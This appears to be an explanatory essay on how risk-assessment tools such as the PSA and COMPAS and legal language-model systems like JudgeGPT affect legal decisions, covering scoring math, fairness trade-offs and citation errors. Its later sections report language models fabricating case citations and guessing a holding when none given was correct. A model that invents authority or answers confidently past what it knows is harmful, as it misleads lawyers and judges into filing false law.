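# How Machine Pattern Detection Changes Legal Decision-Making

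## Pattern-detecting systems and the people who decide

Courts, law firms and public bodies use software that finds statistical patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. These pattern-detecting systems estimate whether a defendant will return to court, identify the documents that matter in a lawsuit, predict who will win it, and draft contracts and memos. In most of these uses, a person still makes the decision that has legal effect. That person may be a judge, a lawyer or an official (any other public employee with legal powers, such as a police officer, prison assessor or benefits caseworker).

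### A bail hearing in Cleveland

In late August 2017, 18-year-old Hercules Shepherd Jr. stood before Judge Jimmy Jackson Jr. in a Cleveland courtroom. An officer had caught him with a small bag of cocaine at a traffic stop two nights earlier and arrested him. According to the Associated Press' *AI in the court*, the judge looked at Shepherd and then at the front of the case file, where a computer-generated score put him at two out of six for the likelihood of committing another crime and one out of six for skipping court. Those numbers made Shepherd a prime candidate for release before trial. The software was new to the court, which first used it on August 30, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial intelligence plays budding role in courtroom bail decisions* (2018).

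Three easily confused things happen in a hearing like this one. The first is the system's output. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors to produce two scores, as Cleveland Municipal Court (2017) explained when it adopted the tool. A score of "two out of six" is an estimate about a person, not an instruction to release them. People in a jurisdiction can separately choose to add instructions by drawing up a table that matches scores to conditions of release, as Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* describes. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* also distinguishes predictions from recommendations in its account of Kentucky, which has scored defendants before trial since 1976.

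The judge must then weigh how likely the defendant is to return to court and whether they threaten public safety, the two considerations set out in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*. The score bears on both, but so do the arguments of the prosecutor and the defence lawyer and whatever else the judge knows of the defendant's circumstances. A representative of the foundation that gave Cleveland the PSA free of charge told Ideastream that the judge always makes the final ruling (*Cleveland Municipal Court to Use New Assessment Tool in Pretrial Hearings*).

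The last step is the legal effect, which is release without conditions, release with conditions, or detention. Only the judge's order produces it. Jackson's order would have bound Shepherd even if Jackson had never looked at the score, and the score alone would not have given Shepherd an order releasing him.

New York City uses a similar tool, but there a higher score favors release. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, describes a case in which Judge Hilary Gingold released a 41-year-old contractor without bail after he scored 25 out of 25 and his lawyer cited the score as "some scientific evidence". City officials call the tool a "release assessment" rather than a "risk assessment". It estimates only whether the person will appear in court, because that is the purpose New York law gives the pretrial decision.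 The tool also places each person in one of three categories, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025), which studied 251,917 of the city's arraignments from 2021 to 2023: release on recognizance (a promise to return, with no bail), "consider all options", and no recommendation for release on recognizance. People have therefore decided what the tool predicts, what to call it, and where to divide the categories before a judge sees the result.

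### Patterns that stand in for thinking

Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado who used to write software for a living, explained how software can contribute to a decision like this without understanding crime, courts or people. Much of the later discussion builds on his explanation. *Machine Learning and Law* (Surden, 2014) argued that the machines of the time could be useful to lawyers even though they could not do the abstract reasoning that legal work seems to demand. For some tasks that people do by thinking, an algorithm can find features in data that go along with the right answer and use them as proxies, producing useful results without anything resembling human thought.

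Surden's example is the spam filter. A person could sort email by reading each message and asking whether it is unsolicited advertising. The software instead compares messages that users have flagged as spam. After enough of them, it may find that messages with the phrase "Earn Extra Cash" are more likely to be spam than wanted mail, and from then on it counts the phrase against new messages. No programmer wrote a rule about the phrase. The phrase doesn't make a message spam, since a friend could use it in a joke, but its association with spam lets the software sort messages without reading them as a person would.

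Five years later, Surden (2019) illustrated the idea with invented numbers in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. Suppose 5% of all email is spam, but 80% of email containing the word "free" is. An email with that word is sixteen times as likely to be spam as email in general, and a filter that diverts every such message will be right 80% of the time. With more examples, the program may detect a second signal, such as mail sent from Belarus, and become more accurate without understanding what "free" means or what Belarus is. Such systems "learn" in the sense that their performance on a task improves with more data, and Surden treats the word as a metaphor.

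One in five messages with the word "free" was wanted but filtered out anyway. Surden therefore limited his 2014 claim to tasks where a good approximation is enough, provided that users understand how accurate the system is and allow for it. That condition is easy to meet for email but not for bail. In a 2019 article, Surden imagines a judge who reads that a defendant has an 80.2% chance of reoffending. Even if the model is accurate, about two in ten such defendants would not reoffend, and statistics can't settle whether that is good enough to keep someone in jail.

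Older legal software instead relied on expert systems, which programmers build by working with specialists to turn their knowledge into explicit rules. In Surden's example, a tax provision that sets a 28% rate for income above $91,000 becomes the line of code "if income is greater than 91,000, then the rate is 28%." Many early projects in artificial intelligence and law, from the 1970s to the 1990s, tried to model statutes and legal arguments this way, and tax software still does so very well. The approach struggled with situations the designers had not foreseen and with concepts, such as "reasonableness," that are hard to spell out. Since about 2000, the field has mostly turned to systems that derive their own rules from data.

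The change from hand-written rules to learned patterns matters for anyone who has to check the result. A lawyer can check a hand-written rule against the statute, but not a learned pattern, because it was never a statement of the law. One can still test how often the pattern turns out correct and ask whether it is fair to rely on. In practice the two kinds mix, and hand-written rules can affect a person's life as much as learned ones. Surden notes that many benefits agencies run on programmed eligibility rules, and Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, points out that rule-based tools may fall outside legal definitions of AI and still have substantial effects on litigants.

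Surden underestimated how much systems could do by extracting regularities from examples, and readily acknowledged it. In 2019, writing an original, persuasive essay was among the tasks that seemed out of reach. Surden's keynote *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2025) reports that in early 2022 GPT-3, a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next), could not produce a coherent legal motion. In March 2023 its successor GPT-4, now long surpassed, drafted one that referred correctly to the facts and the law and had the right format for a federal district court. Surden, like most researchers, had thought this was many years away. Developers still supply examples and the system still extracts the regularities, as the 2014 article described.

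### Lawyers, judges and officials

Surden sorts the people who use these systems into those who administer the law, those who practise it and those who live under it. Judges and officials both belong to the first group, but they are worth separating because they decide different things and answer to different people.

Lawyers decide what to advise, which evidence to use and what to file. They answer to the client, the court that receives the filing and the body that licenses them. Their longest experience with pattern detection comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side obtains documents from the other. Lawyers used to read these one by one. When collections grew to hundreds of thousands and sometimes millions of documents, firms began to train software on examples of relevant documents and let it set aside those that were very likely irrelevant. A lawyer still makes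 the final decision on the rest.

A judge decides between parties, or between the state and a defendant. No superior can tell a judge how to decide a case, so accountability comes from hearings that are normally public, the reasons judges often have to give, and higher courts that can reverse their rulings.

Officials typically make more decisions and make them earlier, often with no opposing lawyer in the room. A caseworker approves or refuses a benefit, a police commander sends patrols to places where software predicts crime, and an investigator follows up a face that a system has matched to a photograph. They answer first to their own agency, which may have bought the system and may expect them to use it. A court becomes involved only if somebody affected brings a challenge, which requires knowing that there is something to challenge.

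### A score, a flag, a forecast, a draft

Scholars have proposed several ways to classify legal AI. Gültekin-Várkonyi reports one that sorts systems by the kind of analysis they perform: identifying the key elements of a legal text, categorising the factors behind a decision, or forecasting a result. Sorting them by the kind of output they produce is more useful to the person who receives it.

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely someone is to do something, such as miss a court date or reoffend. Shepherd's score of two out of six is an example. The judge receives the score with the rest of the case file and can weigh it against the other information there.

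A ranking or flag determines what a person looks at. Discovery software selects some documents for the lawyer to read and leaves others unread. Some court administrations use systems to sort incoming cases by importance. McBride's *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* mentions this practice among the ways such tools steer a person's thinking. A lawyer can disagree with a score after reading the file, but will find it much harder to dispute the omission of a document they have never seen.

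Unlike a risk score, which forecasts a defendant's behaviour, outcome prediction forecasts the court's. Lawyers have always told clients their chances based on experience and instinct, and software now offers a figure drawn from past cases. When Surden gave GPT-4 an invented slip-and-fall accident, it put the plaintiff's chance of winning at about 30%, close to Surden's own estimate. McBride traces machine-learned prediction of judgments back to 1974 but finds very few commercial products that sell it as a service. One difficulty, as Colorado Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Law* notes in a profile of Surden, is that the system has little to go on when the facts of a case are unlike those of earlier ones.

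Drafted text is the newest kind of output and probably the hardest to review with detachment, since it comes in the same form as the finished work. Surden advises lawyers to treat a model's draft like the work of an excellent third-year law student on an internship, which still needs checking before it goes to a judge. But checking for mistakes may not be enough. Surden asked two models whether the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private houses, would stop the governor of Colorado from staying in someone's home. GPT-4 answered that the amendment covers only soldiers, while Anthropic's model Claude answered that it extends to all government officials. Both answers were fluent and confident, with no obvious mistakes. Each depended on a choice about how to read the word "soldier". Judges are supposed to make such choices themselves, but a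 judge who saw only one of the answers might not notice that it involved one.

McBride doubts that any of these systems do legal reasoning, but thinks they shape legal outcomes anyway. A first draft is bound to affect the final document, and if that document is a judgment, those effects have the force of law.

### Whose decision it is

A person has formal responsibility for a decision or document when the law treats it as theirs, whoever or whatever prepared it. A partner who signs a brief is responsible for the paragraphs a junior wrote, and a judge is responsible for a judgment that began as a clerk's memo.

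Courts have applied the principle to software largely unchanged. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Judicial Guidance* stated that judges are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". The judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced an April version that October. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, welcomed the new guidance in the judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) as reinforcing that personal responsibility. The guidance also applies to clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff, who may well be the ones typing the question.

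The earlier guidance also included a less noticed statement that judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. This freedom is old and reasonable, but it means that a judgment the judge reasoned out from the papers can look identical from outside to one the judge approved after skimming a machine's draft. Both have the same legal effect. The judge is formally responsible for the decision in either case, but that does not show how much of the work the judge did or whether the judge was in any position to notice a mistake.

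That gap was fairly small when the person who signed did most of the reading or worked beside the people who did. Pattern-detecting systems can widen it at every stage, from review, where some documents may never be opened by a person, to drafting, where a paragraph may not have been written by one. What changes when the person who signs no longer does all the reading, sorting or drafting?

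## How past cases become a risk score

Hercules Shepherd's risk score of two out of six depended on other people's records. To build a risk score, developers choose an outcome to predict, collect past cases whose outcomes are known, and measure how strongly each recorded fact is associated with that outcome. They turn the measurements into points, and somebody decides which totals count as high.

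### Building the Public Safety Assessment

The foundation now called Arnold Ventures hired two researchers, Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp, to create the PSA. They finished it in 2013, according to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019). The tool predicts three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for a violent offence. According to *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which helps courts use the tool, a missed hearing counts only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, and a new "arrest" can be a citation or summons.

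VanNostrand and Lowenkamp had 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 US jurisdictions, dating from October 2001 to December 2011, and used about 750,000 of them. The records held hundreds of facts about defendants, including their jobs, housing, drug use and mental health. Facts that required an interview did not improve the predictions, so the developers left them out, and court staff can fill in the form without meeting the defendant. The nine factors they kept are age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, any charge already pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, recent and older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

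To weigh the factors, the developers used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Each fact about a person becomes a number x, for example 1 for a pending charge and 0 for none. The method gives each fact a weight b and adds the weighted facts to a constant:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

This sum can be any number, so a second formula turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

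p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the model means finding the weights that produce probabilities best matching what happened in the past cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant is −2 and a pending charge has a weight of 0.7. If everything else is zero, a person has a 12% probability of failing without a pending charge and a 21% probability with one. The odds roughly double because e^0.7 is about 2, and statisticians call this factor the odds ratio.

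Lowenkamp explained that the PSA's points are based on such odds ratios, rounded to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in new places. This loses some of the formula's detail. In the formula, two factors that each double the odds together quadruple them, whereas the form just adds their points. But the simpler arithmetic lets a defence lawyer check the score by hand.

A hypothetical 21-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence has a pending charge, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. For the risk of a new arrest, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) assigns 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. These 7 points convert to a score of 5 out of 6. The defendant also gets a 4 for missing court and a 2 for violence, which is below the 4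 that triggers a "violence flag". Without the pending charge, which may never lead to a conviction, the score for a new arrest would drop from 5 to 3.

If Cleveland used the same tables in 2017, they also account for Shepherd's scores. A score of one for missing court requires zero points, so he had no pending charge, no earlier conviction and no missed court date. Only his age could have given him points for a new arrest, and an 18-year-old can't score lower than two on that scale.

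Stanford Law School's factsheet lists how often people at each score failed in the developers' own data:

| Score | New arrest | New violent arrest | Missed court date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 3 | 23% | 3.9% | 20% |
| 4 | 30% | 4.3% | 31% |
| 5 | 48% | 6.1% | 35% |
| 6 | 55% | 11.1% | 40% |

The rates rise with every step, so the scores separate people by risk. But 60% of those with the highest score for missing court still appeared, and only about one in nine of those with the highest violence score had a new violent arrest. At a violence score of 4, which is enough for the flag, about one in 23 did.

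### COMPAS and its unpublished weights

The best-known risk tool is probably COMPAS, which the company Northpointe (now equivant) first developed in 1998. It is broader than the PSA, and courts, prisons and probation services can use it. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes two main risk scales, one for general reoffending and one for violence. Northpointe designed the general scale to predict a new misdemeanor or felony within two years of the assessment. The violence scale is a weighted sum. A history of violence, breaches of earlier supervision, and problems with work or education raise the score, while an older age at assessment and at first arrest lowers it.

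The guide prints this formula with the letter w in place of every weight. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, challenged that secrecy in court.

COMPAS converts the sum into a decile from 1 to 10 by comparing the person with a "norm group" of other offenders. Typically 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A decile is a rank, so an 8 means that the person scored higher than about 70% of the norm group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. Each agency chooses its norm group, and according to the guide, a low decile may not mean a low risk if the people in that group are very violent.

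Age strongly affects the score. In the guide's example, a hypothetical 51-year-old man with five arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences, the first at 33, and no record of breaching supervision scores in decile 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score in decile 8.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out COMPAS's hidden formula from data on Broward County, Florida. They looked at people with no known criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. Plotted against age, those lowest scores form a curve that falls steeply for young people and flattens later, whereas COMPAS's documentation implies a straight line. Rudin and colleagues could not confirm their reconstruction, because only the company has the real formula.

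Outsiders and the company have disagreed about how many facts go into the score. Rudin and colleagues put it at 137, the number of items on the questionnaire. *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant's reply to other critics who had used the same figure, puts it at six. The gap may partly reflect different ways of counting, since a single input can be a scale built from several questions.

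Both tools are simple by current standards. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that most deployed tools rely on older statistical techniques. The one exception they found, a system used by Pennsylvania's parole board, is a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and combines their answers. More complex methods work best on data with intricate patterns, such as images or text. A defendant's file contains only a few facts, mostly age and criminal history, and the evidence is mixed on whether complex models predict crime better from them.

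### Drawing the line

A risk assessment tool produces a probability or a point total. To divide people into high and low risk, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool flags a case.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 200 would fail if released, either by missing court or by getting arrested again. A tool flags 300 people, of whom 110 would fail. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 110 out of 300, or 37%. It catches 110 of the 200 failures, or 55%. The other 190 people flagged are false positives, meaning they would not fail. Since 800 people in the group would not fail, the false positive rate is 190 out of 800, or 24%.

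The same tool can therefore be wrong about 63% of the people it flags and about only 24% of the people who would have behaved. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of the tool, because the tool classifies 720 of the 1,000 people correctly, while one that never flagged anybody would get 800 right.

Now move the threshold. The tool and the defendants stay the same, and the numbers in the first and last rows are again invented:

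| People flagged | Flagged, would fail | Flagged, would not fail | Failures missed | Precision | Failures caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | 60 | 140 | 50% | 30% | 8% |
| 300 | 110 | 190 | 90 | 37% | 55% | 24% |
| 500 | 160 | 340 | 40 | 32% | 80% | 43% |

Reducing the number of flags from 300 to 120 spares 130 people a needless flag but misses 50 more failures. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At 2.6, the first two rows of the table are equally good. At 15, the third row is better than both, and flagging all 1,000 defendants would be better still. That last result is a reason for caution about the higher estimate, at least where a flag can lead to jail.

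Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and ask whether violent crimes should have a lower one. The PSA's developers made that choice for its violence flag when they set the threshold at four points, and the "yes" or "no" a judge sees depends on it.

### Ranking people and getting the number right

Error rates change with the threshold, so researchers often use a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold chosen. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who fails has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Connecting the points for the three thresholds in the table above gives the invented tool an AUC of about 0.72.

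Real tools do about as well or somewhat worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Their figures come from *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed 11 studies and described the results as typically good to excellent. For sentencing tools, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found a range of 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger independent studies and called performance poor to moderate. The two reviews differ more in how they describe performance than in the figures they report. Fazel and colleagues also found that small studies, and studies co-written by a tool's developers, tended to overestimate how well the tool works.

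AUC measures only ranking. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) points out that it doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Calibration measures that by comparing predictions with what happened. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk of failing go on to fail. If a developer halved every probability in such a tool, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but about 30% of the people given a 15% risk would fail.

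A judge who reads a percentage needs the tool to be well calibrated at least as much as to rank people correctly, yet researchers seldom check calibration. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported any measure of it. Both concerned Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sexual offences. It predicted 90% more reoffenders than there were in one study and 30% more in the other, though the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out good calibration.

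Neither measure shows how often a flag is right when the outcome is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses a relationship long familiar in medicine. A tool's likelihood ratio is the share of failures it catches divided by its false positive rate. The odds of failure after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by that ratio. For the invented tool, the ratio is 55% divided by 24%, or about 2.3. Multiplying the initial odds of 200 to 800 by 2.3 gives odds of about 460 to 800, which is the 37% precision found earlier.

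If only 3% of defendants would be arrested for violence before trial, which is a typical rate, a flag from the same tool would be right about 7% of the time. To be right half the time, the tool would need a likelihood ratio of 32. Pollanen estimates that existing tools reach 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores can't close the gap, because it leaves people in the same order. With a ratio of 4, a court that detained everyone flagged for violence would hold about nine people for each violent arrest it prevented.

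Pollanen chose the 50% benchmark by analogy with "more likely than not", and courts don't detain people on a flag alone. But the developers' figures for the PSA are also well below half, with 11.1% at the highest violence score. Flags are right far more often for common outcomes, such as rearrest for any offense before trial, which happens to roughly 20 to 30% of defendants.

### What the records leave out

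All these measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and the records have two serious faults.

First, arrests are an imperfect record of offending, because police never learn of many crimes and sometimes arrest people who did nothing. The number of arrests also depends on where police patrol. If two people behave identically but one lives on a heavily policed street, that person is more likely to be recorded as rearrested. A model trained on those data will predict more arrests for people who live on such streets, and it will be right about the arrests even though their behaviour is no different. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies of missed court dates, which the court itself records, more than studies of reoffending.

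Policing also affects the facts that go into the score. Pollanen gives a deliberately simple example in which two groups commit violent offences at the same 3% rate and a tool counts ten risk markers, such as earlier arrests. Each marker appears in 15% of non-offenders in the lightly policed group and 35% of those in the heavily policed group. Of the people the tool flags, 64% in the lightly policed group commit violent offences, compared with 11% in the heavily policed group. The size of the effect is uncertain, because real tools don't work quite like this and the gap shrinks a little if heavy policing also leaves more markers on those who do offend, but its direction is hard to dispute.

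The second fault is that nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have come to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is one reason the PSA's developers could use only half of their 1.5 million cases. According to APPR, in the other half, courts had detained the person or the data were incomplete.

The jailed defendants missing from the data are not a random sample. Suppose judges tend to jail defendants who have threatened a witness, which none of the nine factors records. The defendants they release with the same recorded history are a safer group, and the model learns its weights from them. When applied to everyone, it will underestimate the risk from those who made threats. Some studies fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have failed as often as released ones with the same record, which repeats the error.

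Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a better approach, which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used in a 2018 study of bail decisions. When a court assigns cases at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can then use the behavior of people whom only the lenient judges release to estimate how some of those jailed by the strict ones might have behaved. This doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail, so for them the researchers could only try out different assumptions.

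Pollanen concludes that the violence flags would be unreliable even if the missing cases were counted. If the true rate of violence were 6% instead of 3%, a tool would still need a likelihood ratio of about 16 for half of its flags to be correct.

### Why error rates differ between groups

Suppose a tool works equally well for two groups in that half of its flags are correct in each, and it catches 60% of the failures in each. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who would fail, which is 30% in the first and 15% in the second.

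Out of 1,000 people in the first group, 300 would fail, and the tool flags 180 of them. Half of its flags are right, so it also flags 180 of the 700 people who would not fail, a false positive rate of 26%. Out of 1,000 people in the second group, 150 would fail. The tool flags 90 of them and also flags 90 of the 850 who would not fail, a false positive rate of 11%. Someone who would not fail is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, though nobody set the tool up to treat the groups differently.

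Chouldechova derived the general rule:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × share of failures caught

If precision is the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rate and the share of failures caught cannot both be the same. Improving the tool does not remove this limit unless its predictions become perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves. Unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, a tool calibrated within each group cannot match the groups on both the average score of people who fail and the average score of people who do not.

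A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for the first group. It would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Many people would also call that unfair, and it may well be illegal if the groups are racial.

Some fairness measures are compatible. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) shows that a tool can be calibrated within each group and rank people equally well in both. The paper argues against requiring equal score distributions, since a tool can fail that test while doing everything one would want from a probability. This view is reasonable if the score is only there to inform, but less comforting once a score above the threshold leads to jail, because false positives then jail people who would have done nothing wrong. When a flag leads to extra help instead, as some supervision programmes intend,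 a false positive may even benefit the person flagged.

The base rates also come from the records. If heavier policing accounts for part of the difference between 30% and 15%, part of the conflict comes from how the state collected its data, and the equation cannot show how much.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Researchers worked out much of this in response to a public dispute. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Chouldechova recounts that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a high-risk score, while those who did reoffend were about half as likely as their white counterparts to have a low-risk score.

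Equivant "unequivocally" rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a high score meant the same thing for everyone because Black and white defendants above the threshold reoffended at similar rates.

Chouldechova reanalyzed the data on 6,150 Black and white defendants whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and found both sides' figures sound. COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both groups, and its precision was similar for scores above 4. The records showed that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these base rates were so different, equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable. A large imbalance in error rates remained even at a threshold of 7, although critics had objected that ProPublica set the threshold too low.

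ProPublica and Northpointe were mostly answering different questions. ProPublica asked how often the tool labels people who will not reoffend as high-risk, which defendants have good reason to care about. Northpointe asked how often a high-risk label is right, which a judge using the score will naturally want to know. Much of the later research addressed Northpointe's question. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools generally predicted about as well for different racial groups, though three comparisons showed weaker results for defendants of color. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that comparing error rates might have given a different result.

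ProPublica had also argued that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar records. Rudin and colleagues objected that this calculation assumed a linear relationship between age and COMPAS scores. When they used the nonlinear relationship they had found, the scores no longer seemed to depend on race in that way. They also tested a model that used only a defendant's age, and by ProPublica's measure it was as unfair as COMPAS. Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants, so any tool that adds points for youth, as the PSA did for Shepherd, will tend to add them more often for Black defendants.

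## How language models find and write legal text

Like the PSA and COMPAS, which turn a few facts about a person into a number, a language model calculates probabilities from past examples. It uses them to choose each word it adds to a text.

### Predicting the next word

Language models work with tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

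p(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + …)

With only two possible tokens, this calculation reduces to the logistic formula behind the PSA. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. In training, developers adjust the model's weights to give a high probability to the token that actually came next in the text. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic tests rate highly, but the model still writes one token at a time.

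In this process, the model writes legal citations without looking anything up. A US case citation has a rigid form. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", which lists the parties, the volume of a series of law reports, the first page of the decision, the page that supports the point, the court and the year. A model trained on many such citations reproduces the form almost flawlessly. After "Brown v. Board of", it gives nearly all the probability to "Education", because that is how the phrase usually continues. After "Smith v." in a brief about an obscure point of procedure, hundreds of names are possible and perhaps none stands out. The model still produces a name, followed by a volume, page and year that fit it.

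A language model can write a citation that is correctly formatted but false. Liu and colleagues describe the citation "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The volume and page exist, but the case printed there is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

If this account is right, language models should make more errors about material that appears less often in their training text. Results from Japan fit this prediction. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that when models answered the writing part of the exam, 66.9% of their references to past cases were wrong, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. This is probably because a statute's wording is repeated in many documents, while most judgments appear in only a few. Giving the models the text of the law along with the question lowered the error rate.

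Training also tends to reward guessing. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) draws on earlier work showing that if a test counts only correct answers, a model that always answers will outscore one that sometimes admits uncertainty. Demir tested for guessing about legal authority with 5,314 questions. Each used a passage from a US court opinion that cited a case, but Demir removed the description of that case's holding (the legal point it decided). The model had to pick the right holding from five candidates or choose "none". In 1,670 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct.

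Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most were recent but cheap models, and Demir ran them with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so stronger models may do better. Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions without a right one, but it answered "none" in 26% of the questions that did have one. The language models made that second mistake less than 8% of the time. For legal research, the cautious model's errors are probably less harmful, since a needless "none" makes a lawyer search again, while a wrong case can end up in a court filing.

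### JudgeGPT: search first, then write

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages from a document collection and the model uses them to answer. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe one such system, JudgeGPT, in unusual detail. They built it with Pakistan's judiciary for the country's trial courts and tested it in a randomised trial with 1,559 judges.

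JudgeGPT's collection holds 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. The opinions date from 1900 to 2024, so later rulings are missing unless someone adds them. Over such a long period, the collection is also bound to include decisions that later courts overruled or legislatures replaced.

Before any search, software cuts each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens, or very roughly 750 English words. Neighbouring passages share 128 tokens, so a sentence on the boundary keeps some of its context. But a judgment often sets out an argument at length before rejecting it. If the rejection comes two pages later, it falls in another passage, and the argument on its own can look like a statement of the law.

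BM25, a keyword search method, ranks passages by how many words they share with a judge's question, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It is fast and easy to inspect, but it matches words rather than meanings, so a judge who asks about "eviction" could miss the leading case, which uses the word "ejectment".

The ranking also does not reflect whether a case is still good law. A decision that overrules an old rule usually discusses that rule at length, so it closely matches a question about the rule. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* describes how a 2024 version of the commercial tool Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a case called Arturo D. as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", the same tool relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term.

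JudgeGPT then adds the ten highest-ranked passages, about 10,000 tokens, to the judge's question. If the decisive passage ranks eleventh, the model never receives it. The judge may not notice, because an answer based on the other ten reads just as well.

Finally, the model writes an answer under hidden instructions to "only cite cases given to you". It may not follow them, and Mehmood and colleagues describe no automatic step that removes citations from outside the ten passages. The answer draws on the model's training as well as the passages, so some sentences may have no source in the passages. The model can also misstate a passage, for example by presenting an exception as the general rule.

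The footnotes in JudgeGPT's answers link to the sources, so a judge can read the cited passage and check whether it supports the sentence. This is the best protection JudgeGPT offers, but it doesn't help when the search misses a case, because that case has no footnote.

Retrieval is still the standard design. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* reports that the legal products Google and Anthropic launched in 2026 also draw on connected databases, not just the model's training. But retrieval has not ended the errors. In April 2026 a US appeals court found mistakes in a brief a lawyer prepared with CoCounsel, a tool from the research service Westlaw, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

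### The Default Assistant: quote first, then write

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Default Assistant" that a Stanford group built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles and tested with law students. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant never responds, which happens in most debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court. Court staff have to check that the company claiming the debt has met each legal requirement, such as proving the date of the last payment.

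A case file is about 55 pages long, and many of the pages are scans. Software converts them to text and stores each page separately, which keeps tables and headings together. For each requirement, the system retrieves the 4 or 10 pages whose meaning is closest to a query the developers wrote in advance. This search compares numerical representations of meaning, so it can find a relevant page that uses different words from the query.

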